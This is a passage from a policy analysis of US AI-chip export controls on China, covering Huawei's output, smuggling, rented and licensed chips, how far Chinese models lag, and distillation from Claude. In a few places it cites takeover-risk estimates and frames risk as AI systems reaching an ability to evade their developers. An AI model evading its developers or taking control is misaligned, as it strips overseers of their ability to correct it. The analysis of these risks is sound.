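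Both endings start from the same two-month American lead and differ because of the committee's decision. The story therefore doesn't show a longer lead saving the world, though it's fair to say that one would have made the right decision easier. In the good ending, Washington also strengthens its position by giving the leading company most of its American competitors' compute, which no chip control on China would do. A detailed story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but every added detail makes that exact sequence less likely. Because both endings were invented, the story also can't show how often a two-month lead would turn out well.

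The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, has since written *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this plan, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and start again in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The plan would let several companies in more than one country reach similar capabilities, whereas in *AI 2027* one company races ahead. It still needs chips to be scarce and easy to count, but it doesn't need one side to have most of them.

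### Putting a number on lead time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate directly how much lead time matters. He described five scenarios that differ in how much political will there is for safety, and therefore in how much lead time developers can spend on it. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled approach to very powerful AI. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort on safety. He put the chance that AI systems take over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

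These are one informed person's judgements, and lead time explains only part of the difference between the two figures. Under Plan A, governments also care about the risk, safety gets far more money and there is a deal with the main rival. Ten more years under Plan E would presumably not bring the risk down to 7% if nobody used the time. Export controls could not supply ten years anyway, since even Amodei thinks they can gain "a few years" at most. Greenblatt advised working mainly on Plans C and D, the less hopeful middle of his range, where he thought the staff and leaders of AI companies mattered most.

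## What the controls did to China's supply of chips

The race models take a gap between rivals as their starting point. Export controls can widen that gap only if they leave Chinese developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have had. No government publishes a count of AI chips, so analysts estimate the totals from company statements, indictments and press investigations, and their ranges are wide. Many of them count in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the calculating speed of one Nvidia H100. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, because its main improvement is faster memory.

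### How many chips Huawei can make

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Huawei would make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chris McGuire had calculated both figures in December 2025 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He multiplied the number of chips that each company would make by the total processing performance of each chip, which he took from the companies' published plans. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025, in line with a statement by Jensen Huang, and that its output would grow 50% a year. His median case for Huawei was 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and his high case was double those numbers.

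The 4% and 2% figures come from McGuire's high case. In the median case, Huawei starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. Anthropic therefore presented a generous upper estimate as a finding, and the real gap is probably larger.

Huawei's share falls while its output grows because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. By Huawei's own plans, the chips due in 2026 are less powerful than the Ascend 910C it was already selling. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can't get the machines it needs to go beyond the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Some of those dies came from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which made nearly three million for Huawei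 in 2023 and 2024 in violation of the rules.

McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so he was defending rules he had helped to run. His ratio also compares only two companies, leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those of Huawei's Chinese competitors. But other estimates also show a large gap. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith compared 6.89 million American chips for 2026, counted in units of Nvidia's newer B300, with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, or between 1% and 2.3% as many. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's 750,000 newest chips in one year at under 1% of its American competitors' computing capacity.

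### How much compute each country can use

Chinese developers don't depend on Huawei alone, so the gap in what they can use is much smaller than the gap in production. Anthropic's other figure, an American advantage of about eleven to one, refers to use, and it is an estimate of what the ratio would be if the United States tightened its restrictions. Anthropic attributes it to "one study" without giving the study's date or method, but it can be compared with other estimates.

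RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had roughly ten times China's compute. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's compute at about 15% and that of all other foreign countries combined at 10%, which leaves the United States about 75%, or five times China's share. It also estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Spending a quarter as much at 1.6 times the price would buy Chinese companies less than a sixth as much compute.

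The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated the American advantage over China in computing power from chips made in 2026. The advantage would be 21 to 49 times with no exports to China and no smuggling, but 1.2 to 6.7 times with unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips perform much better when they store numbers in four bits instead of eight, and nobody knows how widely developers will use four-bit numbers.

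| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case for Huawei | Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | about 25 times |
| Feith | American and Huawei output, 2026 | 43 to 111 times |
| Institute for Progress, no exports or smuggling | Supply from chips made in 2026 | 21 to 49 times |
| Institute for Progress, unrestricted H200 sales | Supply from chips made in 2026 | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
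| RAND | Total capacity, 2025 | about 10 times |
| AI Futures Project | Share of the world's compute | about 5 times |

Elevenfold is therefore a plausible figure for a world with tighter controls, and perhaps a modest one.

A rough calculation suggests that China owns roughly half as many AI chips as it would have without the controls. According to McGuire, China brought in 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before they began. Figures from the research group Epoch AI imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 1.9 million were in China. If Chinese buyers had kept buying a fifth of the world's chips, they would have owned about 4.4 million. This estimate is crude, because Google, for instance, would not have sold its own chips to China in that proportion. The same calculation suggests that, without smuggling, the controls would have cut what China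 owns by nearly three quarters.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most careful public estimate of smuggling. It puts the amount smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

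They estimated the number in two ways. First, they added up the chips reported in indictments and the press as having left legitimate supply chains, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up by assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of all cases. That rate is a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, they estimated how many dealers sold banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging but is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations use some of the same cases.

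Smuggling also seems to be growing. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024 and supplied around 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because smugglers switched to more powerful chips.

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, though the indictment traces only $510 million worth there. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers would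 have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is less clear. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all the rest, without giving a number, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The chips the audit did not find make up almost 40% of the publicly alleged total in Epoch AI's list. If Nvidia has found them all, the estimate of 660,000 should be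 somewhat lower.

Penalties have been small compared with the trade. The Commerce Department announced almost $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for illegal chip technology shipments to China in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of that, for shipping chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary. The remaining sum, almost $168 million, is less than half of what one Chinese dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold in about three months of 2025.

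### Can smugglers hide a million chips?

Amodei thought smugglers could hide tens of thousands of chips but not millions. Epoch AI's central estimate, counting chips instead of computing power, is that 466,000 were smuggled into China through 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, the price implied by the Super Micro case, they were worth about $14 billion. Grunewald cites a report that one broker helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth $7.5 billion.

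Amodei was therefore wrong about the middle of his scale, because smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, for more money than he thought they could easily hide. He may still be right about the top of the scale, because even the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate is only 1.1 million chips over two years. Many of the big schemes were eventually discovered, as he would have expected, but after the servers had shipped.

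How the chips are distributed also matters, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them in one place, with fast connections between them. Press investigators found dozens of Chinese dealers, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others taking orders for 200 or 300 at a time. Batches this small help a university or a start-up more than they help a frontier company. But developers can get some larger batches. Chinese financing documents, which Moonshot disputes, show the company renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

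Amodei treats smuggling as the way around the controls, but Chinese companies could get a great deal of compute legally. This is a larger gap in his argument than his estimate of smuggling.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed a Chinese company to rent advanced chips in a data centre abroad, as long as no Chinese company owned them. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. Megaspeed was one of the companies that rented out the chips. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security, which makes it hard to distinguish renting from owning.

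No one has measured how much compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60%. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the compute available to China, which is lower than King's figure implies. If renting adds 60% to the compute China owns, and a third of what it owns is smuggled, the two sources make up nearly 60% of the total, so Grunewald must be assuming less renting, less smuggling or both. On either figure, smuggled and rented chips have supplied about as much compute as the chips Chinese companies bought legally or made at home.

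Renting is the easier of the two to stop, because the data centres are large, in known places and outside China. Washington's November rule on renting applies only to exporters who know that Chinese companies will use the data centre, so its effect depends heavily on whether exporters can claim not to know who their customers rent to. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also notes that the government published no country-by-country evidence for the extra restrictions on Singapore, Malaysia and three others. Nobody can yet tell how much rented compute the rule will remove.

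### Chips sold with permission

The controls allowed Chinese companies to buy the H20 from its introduction in 2024 until it was banned in April 2025. They bought almost $18 billion worth in that period, according to Epoch AI. That came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the central estimate for smuggling. The conversion counts only calculating speed, so it understates the H20's value for running models.

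The H200 licences could have covered far more chips. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to a million chips, mostly H200s, giving Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China could make itself that year. Before the government set its conditions, McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute in one year than its own factories could supply annually until 2028 or 2029. The conditions on buyers may not have held. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that they depend on audits inside China, where American officials have little power.

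Very little of this happened. Washington had approved the sales, but Beijing kept the chips out. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October. If it had sold only those 40,000 chips, each would have cost $60,000, roughly double the going price, so many of the chips were probably still outside the mainland. The 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong would add almost a third to the compute that China owned at the end of 2025.

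This weakens the bargaining argument, which assumes Beijing wants chips enough to make concessions for them. In 2025 McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, and Beijing held most of them at the border. Beijing could still be holding out for the Blackwell, but it now seems more likely that it is accepting a shortage so that its own chipmakers have customers.

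### What Chinese executives say about the shortage

Chinese AI companies openly describe the shortage. McGuire writes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, including in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have publicly called limited chips a major constraint. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, said that supplying China with controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry.

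Executives have reasons to say this, since a shortage explains why a company is behind and supports requests for import permits and state money. But an executive in China takes some risk by contradicting the official line that the controls are futile, and most who discuss the subject contradict it anyway. Their testimony also fits the price and production figures.

Even Chinese state media have printed some mixed comments on China's progress. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the *Global Times*, quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. He thinks China can match or beat America at making practical AI cheap. Other analysts told the paper that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already replace the H200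 for many of the jobs in running finished models. If so, the shortage limits the training of new models most, which is what matters for the safety argument.

Restricted access to chips only partly explains the shortage of compute. Anthropic itself writes that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to keep up. A company with a quarter of its rival's budget would be short of compute even if Nvidia could sell it any chip.

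### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang argued for years that America should compete in China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had also described China as "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim that McGuire disputed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. On this view, the US should keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips and software so that Huawei never gets the customers it needs to improve.

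Nvidia stood to earn a great deal from that policy, and its account of the leaks has changed. In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him at the hearing of raising profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had stepped down as chief executive in November, after Nvidia began to investigate his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

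The argument about Huawei's customers may still be right, and people who don't sell chips make it too. But Nvidia's two claims are hard to reconcile. If Huawei were nanoseconds behind, Chinese companies probably would not have ordered hundreds of thousands of H200s, a chip first sold in 2024.

### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Critics mainly argue that the controls gave China a reason to stop depending on American chips. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, Huawei's executives have openly acknowledged that American policy helped transform the company, and Chinese companies that once preferred American chips now increasingly design for Chinese ones. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that depriving China of American chips will make it better at producing its own. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls,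 and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips, having launched the Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip investment fund years before the 2022 controls. This is true, but it only partly answers the criticism. State money can build factories, but it couldn't make Alibaba choose Huawei's chips while better ones from Nvidia were freely available. The controls changed what customers would accept, and Huawei now has buyers who report faults, write software for its chips and pay for the next generation. The Chinese developer Zhipu, for example, built its GLM-5 model on Huawei's chips.

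The better reply is that China still can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography systems, which both sides of the debate think matters. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the chip controls were hastening China's rise, but it praised the limits on chipmaking equipment as a real chokepoint in the near term. Xiang also named advanced lithography as China's remaining bottleneck. A customer base can't help Huawei much if SMIC can't make enough good chips for it. SMIC's reported capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but that total covers all kinds of chips, most of them nothing like an AI processor. China could also meet Ren's target of 70% of the supply chain and still lack the machines that print the finest patterns.

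So for now, the controls on equipment limit the damage that the controls on chips do, but how long that will last is uncertain. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* warns that controls will not stop China from innovating over the longer term, and cites Huawei's recovery after Washington cut it off in 2019 as the precedent. Huawei did recover, but by its own plans it won't have an AI chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027, roughly three years after the H200 went on sale.

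China would probably not become dependent on American chips again even if the United States sold them freely. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it will ration American chips whenever it thinks they threaten its own industry. The controls may have strengthened that attitude, which has not weakened since they were lifted.

### A few years or a few decades

Whether a temporary chip shortage is worth a permanent loss of leverage depends on when dangerous AI arrives. On the slow timetable that Ding defends in ChinAI, the benefits of the controls fade and their drawbacks matter more, including supply chains that future controls can't reach. Washington would then have used up its best leverage long before it needed it. On Amodei's fast timetable, Chinese-made chips come too late to matter.

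Jake Sullivan, who defends strict controls, wrote with Tal Feldman in January 2026 that much depends on whether AI progress speeds up towards superintelligence or levels off. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) uses the same test to support loosening the controls, because AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". The conclusion follows from that premise, but the premise was already doubtful in February 2026 and has become more doubtful since.

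On 20 November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It tracks the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. That length was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Ten days earlier, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* brought the group's forecasts forward. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

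METR's tasks are mostly software, and forecasters have predicted AI advances too early before. Ding could also be right about slow adoption despite these results. But loss of control doesn't depend on wide adoption, so the speed of progress at the frontier matters more for safety. By that measure, the next two or three years matter most. McGuire expects Huawei's output in those years to be 1% or 2% of Nvidia's. During that time, each smuggled or rented cluster gives a Chinese developer computing power it couldn't easily get at home.

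Beijing seems to be betting on slower AI progress. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries and are not aiming for human-level AI. A government with that aim can leave 600,000 processors in Hong Kong while its own chip factories improve. If the November forecasts are right, Beijing is giving up compute in the years when compute matters most, and its own choices will cause some of China's shortage in 2027.

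## How far behind Chinese developers are, and how many are near the frontier

A chip shortage helps safety only if it delays Chinese models or keeps some companies from building them. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls, so the evidence is indirect: how good Chinese models are, when they appear, and how many companies make them.

### DeepSeek as a test case

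DeepSeek released V3, a pretrained model (one that learned mainly by predicting text), in late December 2024. The company wrote in its technical paper that the final training run took about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost just under $6 million.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic checker rewards correct answers and the model learns to reason at length before replying. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that this further training had cost $294,000. R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on mathematics and programming tests.

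Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek could buy it legally until Washington banned it in October 2023. The case for calling the controls a failure was that a company limited to second-best hardware had nearly matched the American leaders for a sum that many start-ups could raise. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply to Amodei on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argued that Chinese open models had caught up with American closed ones and might soon lead.

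Amodei thought that people were comparing the wrong costs. DeepSeek's $6 million covered one training run but not the chips and experiments behind it, while his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He also thought DeepSeek's reported mix of H100s, H800s and H20s was evidence that the controls were working, because a company free to buy any chip would have had only H100s.

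His estimate that V3 trailed American models by seven to ten months has held up. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts V3 level with a Claude model 9.8 months older. The Hugging Face reply objected that he had combined the release date of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the coding quality of a newer version of the same name. The objection is fair but would hardly change the estimate.

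R1 was closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), puts it 130 days behind. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that many days before R1, in September 2024. Amodei's explanation was that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so companies were still spending very little on it and several could get large gains cheaply. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives a similar account in *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, saying that DeepSeek had turned to reasoning models faster than many American companies.

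DeepSeek's two models are therefore weak evidence for or against the controls, because the company trained V3 on chips from before the stricter rule and released R1 when such models were unusually cheap to train. Amodei predicted that the gap between Chinese and American computing clusters would "grow greatly" in the next generation, and estimates of chip supply suggest he was right. If compute determines how good models are, Chinese models should have fallen further behind by 2026.

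### Turning test scores into months

Raschka's method is the simplest. He takes the day a developer publishes a model's weights and counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

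A lag measured like this grows by a day each day and drops when a new model appears, so it depends heavily on the date of measurement. It also depends on what counts as release. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), only 52 days after Fable 5.1.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates the gap between American and Chinese models with a method from school examinations, treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, plots the abilities against release dates, and measures how many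 months separate the American and Chinese lines.

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, lagged the frontier by about eight months. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

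Other testers reached very different answers for the same model. These are lags in months for two Chinese models at release:

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the developer chose | about 2 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| UK government, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| UK government, simulated network attacks | more than 7 | just under 7 |
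| US government, several subjects combined | about 8 | 6 |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The last figure for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

The choice of tests explains most of the spread. Developers report the tests their models do well on, and answers to public tests can end up in training data. CAISI included some tests it keeps private, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 78%, but on a school mathematics contest they scored 97% and 100%. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones.

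CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and would look better if the gap were long. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and the British institute, which has no such stake, also found longer lags than the public indexes show. For loss of control, performance on long, unfamiliar tasks matters more than performance on school mathematics, so the longer estimates of the lag deserve more weight.

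*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models' scores at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages are less useful than estimates in months, because a percentage gap shrinks whenever both countries' models approach full marks, even if the better model is still far ahead on harder work.

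### What the public figures leave out

Raschka measured open-weight models, which are not the same as Chinese ones. A Chinese company could keep a better model private. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be starting to do so, but there is little sign of it among the strongest Chinese models. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 is slightly ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus from three weeks earlier, and Zhipu and Moonshot both published the weights of stronger models after Anthropic's remark.

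Unreleased American models matter more, because they can make the gap larger than public comparisons show. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57, GPT-5.5 at 41 and GLM-5.2 at 21. A comparison of only publicly available models would have missed nearly half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but nobody outside those companies knows how good they are.

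Hacking is the best-measured dangerous skill. The AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented as a sign of how fast China was moving. But the government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, against 28.5 for those models. It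 took full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while they did so in about 20. Amodei's range was reasonable, though the actual gap has been closer to six months.

Future cyber comparisons may understate Moonshot's skill, because the company says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A low score for that model would partly reflect that decision.

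A widening gap in chips has not yet produced a clearly widening gap in models, although Amodei's argument implies that the lag has grown. Epoch AI put the average general lag of open models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a change too small to support a conclusion. Raschka's figures for the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. But progress has sped up, so a lag of three or four months in 2026 covers more improvement than the same lag did in 2024.

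### How many developers are near the frontier

The fewer-developers argument depends on how many developers are near the frontier. Here, a developer counts as near the frontier if it has released a model at least as good as the best public model of six months earlier. Six months is how long Amodei suggested American companies might spend on safety, so any developer counted here could catch up with a leader that stopped for that long.

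| Date | Near the frontier | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | 0 |
| End of February 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek | 1 |
| Early December 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Moonshot; possibly Meta, xAI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Xiaomi | 1 to 4 |

At the end of 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, no other company had released a model that matched it. Google and Anthropic caught up early in 2024. In the last row, Amazon qualifies by about five days on Raschka's figures. The doubtful cases are companies whose scores are missing or conflict. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, names Meta, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among the companies whose models K3.1 Pro overtook in October. On CAISI's stricter tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was exactly six months behind the frontier at its release and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was further behind,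 so a strict count might include no Chinese companies.

Fewer developers are at the very top. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, with Google close behind. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index that month, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of the best OpenAI and Google models then listed, both at 53.

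Export controls have not visibly reduced the number of Chinese companies near the frontier. That number rose from none to at least one during four years of restrictions, and CAISI had already remarked in November 2025 on how many Chinese companies were reaching the front rank of open models. Other Chinese companies might have joined them if chips had been plentiful. The argument that controls reduce the number of developers depends on those companies, but no one can name them.

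The effect of removing Chinese developers from the frontier depends on the total number of developers there. If each developer has a 5% chance of losing control, removing the one certain Chinese company from a list of five lowers the combined risk from 23% to 19%. Removing four from a list of ten lowers it from 40% to 26%.

### Why a fixed ability spreads anyway

The count above measures developers against a frontier that keeps moving. Loss of control may instead depend on a fixed level of ability at which a system can evade its developers, and more developers reach any given level every year. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching a given ability falls, so more organisations can afford it. They call this the access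 effect. The same savings let the richest developers train still better models, which they call the performance effect, so the leaders can stay ahead even as others reach the abilities they had earlier.

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls fourfold a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later, about $6 million after two years and $1.6 million after three. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek trained V3.2 in late 2025 with about a fifth as many, and it scored 146 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-4's 126. One developer had reached GPT-4's level by the end of 2023. By May 2026 at least nine had passed it, four of them Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind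 the frontier.

This gives a rough way to turn a chip shortage into a delay. If training costs fall fourfold a year, making training *k* times as expensive for a rival delays that rival by log₄ *k* years. The AI Futures Project estimates that controls raise Chinese compute costs by 60%, which would mean a delay of about four months. A tenfold increase would mean a delay of about 20 months.

Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that by 2027 a developer limited to chips below the export limit would pay about ten times as much for training, if the limit stayed fixed and the controls worked perfectly. He expected such developers to still match frontier models, but two to three years late. Two years after his report, the extra cost looks closer to 60% and the lag closer to three to eight months. Much of the difference is because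 his conditions didn't hold. Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented them abroad and bought the H20 legally. Scharre also expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier while older abilities spread quickly, and that has happened.

### Distillation

The amount of compute needed to train a model of a given ability is falling, but this does not fully explain how well Chinese companies have done with few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months before. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth as much training compute. A fourfold yearly fall in the compute needed would explain only a halving over that period. Part of the remaining gap may be error, since Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot also has very good engineers, and distillation may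 have helped.

The owner of a strong model has spent money to learn what good answers look like. An imitator can learn the same thing cheaply by collecting enough of the model's answers. The imitator needs only an account with the owner, so a ban on chip sales does nothing to stop this.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

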